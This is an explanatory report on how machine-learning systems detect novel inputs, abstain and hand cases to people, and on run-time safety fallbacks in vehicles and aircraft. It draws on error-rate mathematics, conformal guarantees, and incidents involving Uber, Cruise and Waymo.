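A detector that uses a network's features can only detect differences that those features represent. The National Academies committee argues that this is a basic limit on novelty detection, because networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new object differs from known ones only in ways those features don't capture, the network may represent it as one of them.

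The invented road network shows how this can happen. Width is enough to tell cars from pedestrians, so it is the only feature the network learns. The Mahalanobis distance flags the fallen tree because the tree is unusually wide. But a sofa 1.8 meters wide has the same features as an average car, so its distance is zero and no threshold can flag it. The network's confidence, 92%, is also unremarkable. Software that treats the sofa as a car may then wrongly predict that it will move away.

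The usual reply is to train on larger and more varied data. A network that also had to tell cars from furniture, animals and buildings would need features for material and shape, and these would probably separate the sofa from the cars. Many recent detectors start from networks trained on huge collections of pictures. The committee acknowledges this work but doesn't consider it a guarantee. It lists two open questions: how much training on pictures from unrelated tasks reduces the risk, and whether artificially generated pictures could add the missing variety.

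The results so far support both sides. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet had a lower error rate on accepted cases than a smaller network on every dataset except wildlife. This was because it made fewer errors overall, and its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ImageNet data.

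*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a novelty detector on CLIP and DINOv2, two networks trained on very large picture collections. The detector is meant to improve on older methods such as the energy score, which combines the raw scores of all classes into one number. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the energy score also accepted about 57% of unfamiliar ones. Using a large network evidently doesn't make every detector reliable, though a method that uses the network's features better may be much more reliable.

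The remaining risk is hard to measure because developers can't collect examples of everything they failed to anticipate. When they find such examples, they usually add them to the training data, so the examples are no longer new to the network. The National Academies committee suggests keeping some of these examples out of training and testing the detector on them. The results would apply to future novel inputs only if those inputs resembled the held-out examples.

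## How far does abstention lower the error rate, and what does it cost?

Engineers have to choose the threshold score at which a system hands a case to a person. A strict threshold lets fewer errors through but sends people many cases that the network got right. The best threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much harm an error does.

### Chow's rule

In papers of 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that recognizes characters should abstain. Let p be the probability that the network is wrong about a particular case, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a human review. If the network decides, the average cost is p × L. If a person decides, it is c, assuming for now that the person is always right. The network should therefore decide only if

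p < c / L

In the earlier radiology example, a review costs $20 and an error $200,000, so the threshold is 1 in 10,000. If the network's confidence scores are calibrated, p is 1 minus the confidence, so the network should decide only when its confidence is above 99.99%. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Chow for the result that when class probabilities are calibrated, no other score works better than the highest class probability.

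The break-even rule for automation has the same form as Chow's rule, but it applies to the average error rate rather than to each case. Suppose a network reads 10,000 scans. On 9,900 of them its chance of error is one in a million, and on the other 100 it is 1 in 200. The average is about 1 in 19,600, so the network passes the break-even test, and letting it read every scan saves about $98,000. Under Chow's rule, a person reads the 100 hard scans. That costs $2,000 and avoids half an error on average, worth $100,000, so the saving doubles to about $196,000.

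A network with a high average error rate can also be worth using. Even if it is wrong on 3% of scans, it can be used for those where its chance of error is below 1 in 10,000, provided its confidence scores identify them.

If the reviewer is wrong about the case with probability h, the condition becomes p − h < c / L. People probably make most of their errors on the same cases that are hard for the model, so referring those cases may help less than we would expect from the simple rule.

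The rule is hard to apply. To prove such a low error rate, a hospital would need 30,000 error-free scans, all of which the network answered with at least 99.99% confidence. The harm from each kind of mistake can also be hard to estimate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages. They start instead from an error rate that the user will tolerate, and look for the threshold that achieves it with the fewest rejections.

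### The curve of error against coverage

Each confidence threshold determines the network's coverage, which is the share of cases it decides, and its error rate on those cases. Plotting error rate against coverage for all thresholds gives a curve. At 100% coverage, the network has its ordinary error rate, say 3%. If every wrong answer had a lower confidence score than every right one, the error rate would fall to zero once the network had rejected the 3% of cases with the lowest scores. If the scores were random, the error rate would stay at 3% however many cases the network rejected. Real networks fall between these two extremes.

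Geifman and El-Yaniv measured points on this curve for ResNet-50, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on accepted test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 95% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 88% | 4.6% |
| 3% | 71% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 59% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 38% | 0.9% |

As the target error rate falls, each further reduction requires rejecting more pictures. Lowering the target from 7% to 5% means rejecting another 6% of the pictures, while lowering it from 2% to 1% means rejecting another 21%. Most users would also see worse results, because these figures allow the network five guesses. When only the first guess counted, a 2% target reduced coverage to 26%. Newer networks make fewer errors and would probably reject fewer pictures, but a 1% error rate is still a hundred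 times the radiology threshold.

### A monitor that catches 80% of errors

Engineers often describe a monitor by the share of errors it catches and the share of correct outputs it flags. Suppose a network gets 300 of 10,000 cases wrong, and its monitor catches 80% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred to a person | 485 | 240 | 725 |
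| Accepted | 9,215 | 60 | 9,275 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

The network still decides about 93% of the cases, and the error rate on them is 60 / 9,275, or about 0.65%, less than a quarter of the original 3%. In general, if e is the network's error rate, d the share of errors caught and f the share of correct outputs flagged,

error rate on accepted cases = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

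Whether a 0.65% error rate is good enough depends on how accurately people would read the same scans. Reviewing the 725 referred scans would cost $14,500, compared with $200,000 for having people read all 10,000. But the network's 60 remaining errors would cost $12 million, so people who never erred would be far cheaper. If radiologists were wrong on 2% of scans, they would make 200 errors. With the monitor, the network and its reviewers would together make about 75, or about 130 if the referred scans were so hard that reviewers got 10% of them wrong.

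Reaching an error rate of 0.01% is much harder, because less than one error could remain among the accepted cases. The monitor would have to catch about 99.7% of the 300 errors, even if it flagged no more correct outputs than before.

A real monitor would flag more cases. If its scores for correct and wrong outputs followed two bell curves of the same width, the hospital would have to lower the alarm threshold until the monitor referred about 75% of all cases. The hospital would then only break even compared with using people who never err, because the riskiest accepted cases would cost more than they saved. Chow's rule would refer those cases to a person too, which would reduce coverage to about 14% and save about $16,000 per 10,000 cases.

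False alarms also make up a larger share of referrals when the network makes fewer errors. In the table they make up two thirds. If a better network made only 30 errors and the monitor worked as before, it would refer about 523 cases, of which 24 would be errors. Reviewers would find nothing wrong in 95% of the cases and might stop looking carefully.

### A guaranteed error rate

If engineers pick the threshold that just meets the target on cases with known answers, it can miss the target on new cases, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) points out in a study of software that identifies molecules. This happens because a finite sample can make a threshold look safer than it is.

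Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this. For each threshold, they count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. If there are no errors among n accepted cases, this limit is the rule of three at a higher confidence level. A search by repeated halving tries only about 15 thresholds on a sample of 25,000 pictures, and the method divides the permitted chance of a wrong limit among them. It then picks the threshold with the greatest coverage among those whose limit is below the target.

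For the ImageNet results above, the chance that the true error rate exceeded the target was less than 0.1% for each target. In testing, the measured error rate was below the target every time. This guarantee requires that the new cases come independently from the same source as the old ones. It doesn't require good confidence scores, but if the scores are poor, the network may have to reject nearly everything. Jürgens and colleagues found, for example, that uncertainty about a molecule's individual features was a poor guide to whether the software had picked the right molecule.

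The method also needs a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate of 0.01% with the same certainty, a hospital would need nearly 100,000 accepted cases with no errors.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different guarantee, which limits the average loss on the next case. The loss can be any measure of harm with a known maximum, B. The system has a setting, λ, that makes it more cautious, and the loss on a case must never rise as λ increases. Engineers calculate R(λ), the average loss on n past cases, and choose the smallest λ for which

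n / (n + 1) × R(λ) + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest average loss they will accept.

The second term gives the next case the maximum possible loss, so the chosen setting keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. The cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. The next case is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is also at most α. With a maximum loss of 1 and an α of 0.01%, the method needs at least 9,999 past cases, even if the system made no errors on them.

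Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a network that marks polyps in pictures of the gut. The loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the network missed, and the target was 10%. They chose the setting on 1,000 pictures, tested it on 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random divisions of the data. The loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between divisions. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, the loss exceeded 10% in more than four in ten divisions, though some of the variation comes from the small test sets.

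This is consistent with the guarantee because, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, the guarantee is an average over both the past data and the new case. A hospital calibrates its system once, and an unlucky sample could leave the error rate above the promised level. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee suits a hospital better because it limits the chance of that happening.

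Another problem with using conformal risk control for abstention is that the error rate on accepted cases can rise when the system becomes more cautious. If the system accepts 100 cases and gets one wrong, the rate is 1%. If a stricter threshold removes 50 of the right answers and keeps the wrong one, the rate is 2%. The original method can limit the share of all cases that the network accepts and gets wrong, which is how the bank counted misread checks. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter, the expected loss may exceed the chosen limit by almost any amount.

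Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a corrected limit for abstention. If engineers choose the lowest threshold that meets the target α on n past cases, the error rate on accepted new cases is at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × K / (n + 1)

Here K measures how unstable the threshold is. Engineers estimate it by ranking the cases by confidence, leaving out one case at a time, and recording the largest number of places the threshold moves. They repeat this on resampled data and average the results. With 10,000 past cases, a target of 1% and a K of 5, the limit is about 1.1%, which most users would accept. With the same number of cases and a target of 0.01%, even a K of 1 gives a limit of 0.03%, three times the target.

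### When cases are not exchangeable

Exchangeability can fail because of how calibration data is chosen, even when conditions haven't changed. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) tested methods that predict a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. One task was to predict the remaining life of turbofan engines. Calibrating a simple conformal method on engines that the model hadn't trained on gave ranges that contained the true value 96% of the time. Calibrating it on randomly chosen measurements, many from engines in the training set, lowered this to 90%, and to 78% for the stage of engine life where the method did worst. A hospital could make the same mistake by putting one scan of a patient in the training set and another in the calibration set.

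Larger shifts from the training data made the predicted ranges less reliable. The benchmark covered 12 methods and seven engineering datasets. Its tests included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data and a power plant's output in hotter weather. Under the most severe shifts, the 11 methods that always gave a range captured the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average, depending on the method.

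The remaining method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, and abstains by returning no usable range when too few of them do. Under the severe shifts, it abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on every case in three datasets. This was the right response because the past data contained little or no information about the new conditions, but it left people to handle most cases. The ranges it did return were not always reliable. For old concrete, it returned about eight ranges in each run, and only 67% of them contained the true strength.

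Some changes in conditions don't show in the inputs. One model was trained on data from cheap air-quality sensors up to the end of November. In winter the sensor readings stayed mostly within the familiar range, but their relation to the actual pollution changed. In the months from December to March, one conformal method's ranges captured the true value 86% to 93% of the time, and another's only 69% to 74%. Tests on the earlier months showed no sign of this. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the guarantee to data that are not exchangeable, but Lawal and colleagues point out that no calibration method can give a guarantee for conditions its data don't cover.

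These tests concern predicted ranges, so they don't show directly how many wrong answers a classifier would let through. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested this with 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is now old, and it stated its own confidence in each answer. With up to 18 frames from each video, a confidence threshold lowered the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, with the model answering 64% of the questions. When Ortiz supplied only 6 frames, the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9.

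Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect how much it has seen. The threshold worked better than this suggests, since coverage fell to 54% and the error rate on accepted questions stayed near 9%. Only about 190 questions were accepted at first and 160 afterward, so the true error rates could easily differ by several points.

### How an average can hide a group

A network can meet a guaranteed limit on its overall error rate and still serve some people badly. Suppose it accepts 9,000 routine scans and 1,000 scans of patients with an unusual anatomy, and is wrong on 0.5% of the first group and 5.5% of the second. Its 100 errors meet a 1% target, but it misjudges about one in 18 of the patients with an unusual anatomy. At another hospital, where the accepted scans are split equally between the two groups, the error rate would be 3%, even though the network is no less accurate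 on either group.

An average error rate guaranteed for a group can hide a higher rate in a smaller group within it, or even for a single patient. Lawal and colleagues note that no method working from a limited sample can guarantee its accuracy for every individual input. Chow's rule bases abstention on the chance of error in each case, so a guaranteed average isn't enough to show that a system follows the rule.

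Abstention can make the differences in error rate between groups larger. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts. In each, networks tend to learn a shortcut that works for most cases and fails for some. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then often misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated.

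Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy in all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-lowest group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. For the chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the network abstained more. In a task about hair color, it fell steadily because, within that group, the network was most confident when it was wrong.

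Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the network's confidence in an answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins close to zero, so the accuracy on the rest depends on how many lie on each side of zero. For example, if a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the network rejects every case with a confidence below 1, accuracy rises from 93% to 99% when the group's average margin is 1.5 but falls from 31% to 18% when it is −0.5. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises a group's accuracy if the network is right on more than half of the group's cases, and lowers it otherwise.

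Few hospitals would use a network if they had checked a group of patients and found it wrong about most of them. The danger is greater for groups that nobody has checked, because the overall figures improve while the figures for those groups get worse.

### Separate thresholds and their cost

One remedy is to make the network better at the hard cases before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues trained networks with group DRO, which reduces the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, instead of the average loss over all examples. With these networks, abstention raised the accuracy of the worst group in all five datasets, about as quickly as it would have if abstentions had been spread evenly across groups. Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, which many datasets lack.

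Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's past cases, without changing the network. But if each threshold has a 5% chance of missing its target, the chance that at least one of ten misses can be as high as 50%. Engineers can keep that chance to 5% by allowing each threshold only a 0.5% chance of missing, but each group then needs more data. For a limit of 1 error in 10,000, each group would need about 53,000 accepted cases without an error, or 530,000 for all ten.

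*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges groups in a tree to reduce this problem, for instance with all questions at the top, subjects below and difficulty levels within each subject. The system first applies the threshold of the smallest group that contains the question. If that group has too few past cases to set a reliable threshold, or the question does not meet it, the system tries the next larger group.

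The tests used small language models on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials. With the tree, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on a set of science questions, though their true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Their coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with the single threshold. On a second, broader set of questions, those two models either abstained on everything or still exceeded the limit for some group.

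These methods protect only groups defined in advance, and people belong to several groups at once. Angelopoulos extends his approach to overlapping groups, such as race and sex in predictions of reoffending, but he still has to define the groups first. Separate thresholds also make the network refer more cases from the groups it handles badly. The referred patients get a human decision, which may be safer but may also take longer. Jones and colleagues leave open how to judge whether such differences in coverage are fair.

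## What can a vehicle or aircraft do when it cannot simply stop deciding?

A hospital can leave a doubtful scan until a radiologist is free, but a car traveling at 45 miles an hour covers 20 meters every second, even if its software has not produced an answer. If the software stops deciding, someone or something else has to steer and brake. That could be a simpler program, a driver, or a set routine for stopping the car, sometimes with advice from a person in a remote office.

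### A simple controller behind a complex one

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex design, in which a simple controller stands by to take over from a complex one. Engineers also call this approach run-time assurance. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The 777's normal flight controller uses sophisticated new software, while a secondary controller uses the well-tried control laws of the older 747.

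With a neural network as the complex controller, the design works like this:

1. The network proposes an action, such as keeping the present speed. Nobody has to prove that its proposals are safe.
2. A monitor reads the state of the vehicle, including its speed, position and distance from hazards, and calculates where the action could take it.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could still bring the vehicle to safety from there. If it could, the action goes ahead.
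4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over. Engineers have verified this controller in advance, which is feasible because it does so little.

The cycle repeats many times a second. The monitor only has to check whether the vehicle could still recover if the network were wrong, not whether the network is right.

Suppose the simple controller brakes at a rate a, after a delay of t seconds. A car moving at speed v then needs a clear distance of

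v × t + v² / (2a)

A car traveling at 20 meters per second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 meters per second squared, needs 10 + 40 = 50 meters to stop. The network can control the car without restriction until a stationary obstacle is 50 meters away, and then the car brakes. At 70 miles an hour, the stopping distance is more than 110 meters, so the sensors have to detect obstacles at least that far away. Allowing for a wet road, where the car might brake half as hard, raises the 50 meters to 90, but the car would then brake much earlier than it needs to on dry roads.

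The monitor also takes time to calculate. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) show in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that if the fallback needs h seconds and the monitor observes the vehicle every ε seconds, each check has to cover the next h + 2ε seconds. The extra time is needed because the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor calculates and until the next result is ready. For a car that takes 4 seconds to stop and a monitor that runs ten times a second, each check has to cover the next 4.2 seconds.

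Henzinger and colleagues' monitor checks a certificate, a mathematical function that is negative in every unsafe state and must stay at or above zero as the vehicle moves. Proving this in advance for every possible state can be impractical. A grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions, such as position and speed in three directions, has a trillion points, but checking a single path through it takes only about 100. The exact path can't be predicted, so the monitor checks a small region that should contain every path the vehicle could take in the next few seconds. They tried this on a satellite approaching another spacecraft. The guarantee fails if the vehicle can leave the predicted region, for example because a thruster is stronger than the model assumes.

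### Pulling up and taxiing

In 2014 the U.S. Air Force began equipping F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be disoriented or may have fainted in a hard turn. The system repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies this recovery maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

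*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design, Integration, & Flight Test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) ranks the system's design requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Not impeding the pilot ranks above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until almost any pilot would already have pulled up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

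Ground-collision avoidance suits the Simplex design unusually well because engineers know how an F-16 pulls up and the terrain is fixed. The terrain map doesn't show other aircraft, so the system can't prevent midair collisions.

Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the design to a neural network that used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft had drifted from the centerline. A conventional controller steered by that estimate. Several different monitors checked for signs that the estimate was unreliable or that the aircraft might leave the pavement, in which case the system could stop the aircraft. In their demonstration, this kept the aircraft safe even when the network was defective. The fallback was easy because the aircraft was on the ground. An aircraft about to land can't stop, so its simple controller has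 to be able to make it climb away and fly another approach.

A monitor depends on accurate information about the vehicle's state. A fighter can calculate its height from navigation instruments and a map, but a car has to detect pedestrians with cameras and other sensors, usually using neural networks to interpret the data. If the network misses a pedestrian and the monitor uses the network's list of obstacles, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too. The National Academies committee describes the same weakness in detectors meant to keep a car within its operating domain. For instance, a detector that uses machine learning to recognize fog will sometimes be wrong.

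### A monitor that may be perfect

A simple monitor can also make it easier to show that the whole system is safe. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. The first is complex and fails on a share p of demands, which are occasions when the system has to act. The second is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it will never fail in use, and q is the probability that it isn't.

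If the second channel is perfect, the system can't fail. If it isn't, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that it fails every time the first channel does. This gives

probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p × q

If a network fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that its monitor is perfect, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take 300,000 demands without a failure, while showing that the network meets its own target takes only 3,000. The rest of the argument depends on the engineers' confidence in the monitor, which has to come from proofs, reviews and the monitor's simplicity, because no test can measure the 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect.

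The calculation does not assume that the channels fail independently. A monitor is either perfect or not, and this doesn't change when a demand is difficult. But an assessor who is unsure of both p and q may have a shared reason for doubt. The engineers may have misunderstood the task, for example, and built the same misunderstanding into the network and the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for such a shared fault and assuming that the system then always fails. The limit becomes

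C + (1 − C) × p × q

In the example, if C is just 1 in 1,000, the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 990, and the shared fault accounts for almost all of it.

A monitor can also fail by acting when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a separate risk because an unnecessary emergency maneuver can cause an accident that the complex controller would have avoided.

### Programs that fail together

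A simpler design would use two ordinary channels. If each network fails on 1% of cases and the failures are independent, both fail on only 1 case in 10,000. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written by separate teams fail independently.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defense task, all from the same specification and without consulting one another. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. On average, each version failed on about 0.07% of the cases, and six never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent, and on some cases as many as eight failed at once. The programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult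 parts of the problem.

Eckhardt and Lee had shown a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, that multiplying error rates can greatly underestimate how often two programs fail together, simply because some cases are harder than others for every program. Suppose that 99% of pictures are easy and a network misreads 0.1% of them, while the other 1% are hard and it misreads 90% of those. Its overall error rate is about 1%. A second network has the same rates, and its errors on each type of picture are independent of the first network's. Both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the hard pictures, so they fail together on about 0.81% of all pictures, which is about 81 times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying their overall error rates.

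Two networks trained on similar data are likely to make errors on the same pictures, because both training sets contain few examples of them and the same people may have labeled those examples wrongly. Littlewood and Rushby's result doesn't help here, because hardly anyone would claim that a trained network is perfect, so q is close to 1 and the limit p × q is only slightly lower than p. A second network can still catch some errors, but engineers have to test the two together to find out how many.

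### Braking too late in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's software did |
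|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed the classification several times, between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | Classified it as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Classified it as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

The car was traveling at about 43 miles an hour. If it could brake at 7 meters per second squared, it had to start braking about 26 meters, or 1.4 seconds, before reaching Herzberg. The software had detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact. But it discarded her earlier movements whenever it changed her classification, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

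Uber had added the one-second delay because its software often reported dangers that didn't exist, and sudden braking for no reason can cause a crash. During the delay, the car waited while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. If a crash was unavoidable by the end of the delay, the software would not brake at full force. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with that system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

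Uber's engineers were right to worry about false alarms, which are dangerous on the road. But they delayed the response to every alarm, including correct ones, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. With a better monitor, they could have shortened the delay. Volvo's simulations suggest that a simple braking system that worked independently of the network's changing classifications would probably have saved Herzberg's life.

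### Drivers who have to take over

The operator in Tempe spent about a third of the trip looking down, mostly at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

Attentive drivers also need time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between a request and the driver's first response. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers 85 meters in that time. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator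 to take over when there was no emergency. The median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for those who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds, so an engineer who plans for the average driver will give some drivers far too little time.

In another simulator study, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers who took back the wheel needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering was stable again.

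*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes a more worrying result from a test track. The car had steered itself very reliably for about half an hour when an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag, appeared in the lane. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had apparently expected the car to steer around it.

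Professional pilots can fail at a sudden handover too. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings disagreed. French investigators found that the readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The crew, startled and confused, put the aircraft into a stall, and it hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The monitor had correctly detected a fault, but the pilots had to take over when their instruments were least reliable.

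### Pulling over in San Francisco

A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it needs another fallback. Engineers call the goal of this fallback a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The car might stop in its lane, pull over to the curb or drive to a parking lot. The safest option depends on what is around the car, which its software may no longer be able to identify reliably.

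On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her at about 19 miles an hour, and stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after minor collisions to avoid blocking traffic. The software had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were still in view of a side camera. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to make them stay where they were after more types of collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash could have happened once every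 10 million to 100 million miles.

The Simplex design requires a simple, verified fallback controller, which Cruise's car did not have. To pull over, the car had to find a clear path to the curb using the same perception system that had just misunderstood the crash. Staying still would have been much safer for this pedestrian. But it can cause problems when many driverless cars do it at once, as happened in the same city in December 2025.

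### Remote help and the power cut

Driverless taxis can also ask people for advice. In remote assistance, office staff look at the car's camera images and answer questions, such as whether a street is closed. Waymo says its staff don't drive the car and its software can reject their advice. This is a form of abstention, because the car can wait for an answer if it has already slowed or stopped.

Remote assistance is affordable because one person can help many cars. Cruise said in 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that its cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. At those rates, a fleet of 829 cars would need about 25 assistants on average and would have at least 41. If half of the cars asked for help at once, each assistant would have about ten requests.

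On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests caused a backlog. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the cars performed fairly well at first but had more trouble as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025).

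*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times between noon and 11 p.m., or almost twice per car. In 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to move it. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car. The city does not know how long most of the stops lasted because Waymo claimed the details were confidential.

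A driverless taxi blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another was in the way of firefighters at the burning substation, who had to spend time moving it. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., presumably because cars already on the streets still had to leave. SFMTA cautions that its records don't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

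Stopping to request help with a dark intersection is sensible for a single car. The plan failed because hundreds of cars met the same problem on the same evening, and the same staff had to handle all their requests. An average request rate doesn't show this danger. The city had some warning, because its dispatchers had called the hotline five times without an effective response during an earlier emergency in June 2025.

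Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It responded to the blackout by giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively." This makes a backlog less likely, but the cars also decide more cases alone, so the company needs to be confident that they handle dark intersections well. Hiring more assistants would reduce the backlog without that risk. SFCTA reports that at a March 2026 hearing, Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it had per car or when its capacity would grow.

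### Construction zones and floods

An operator can also abstain in advance by keeping its cars away from conditions they can't handle, but it has to know which conditions those are. In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, attributes the problem to software that failed to recognize the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

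Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had made some operational changes, then restricted it again in May. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reports that the May pause covered San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The company began updating the software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25. The new software slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, and other changes let remote staff do more if a car enters one.

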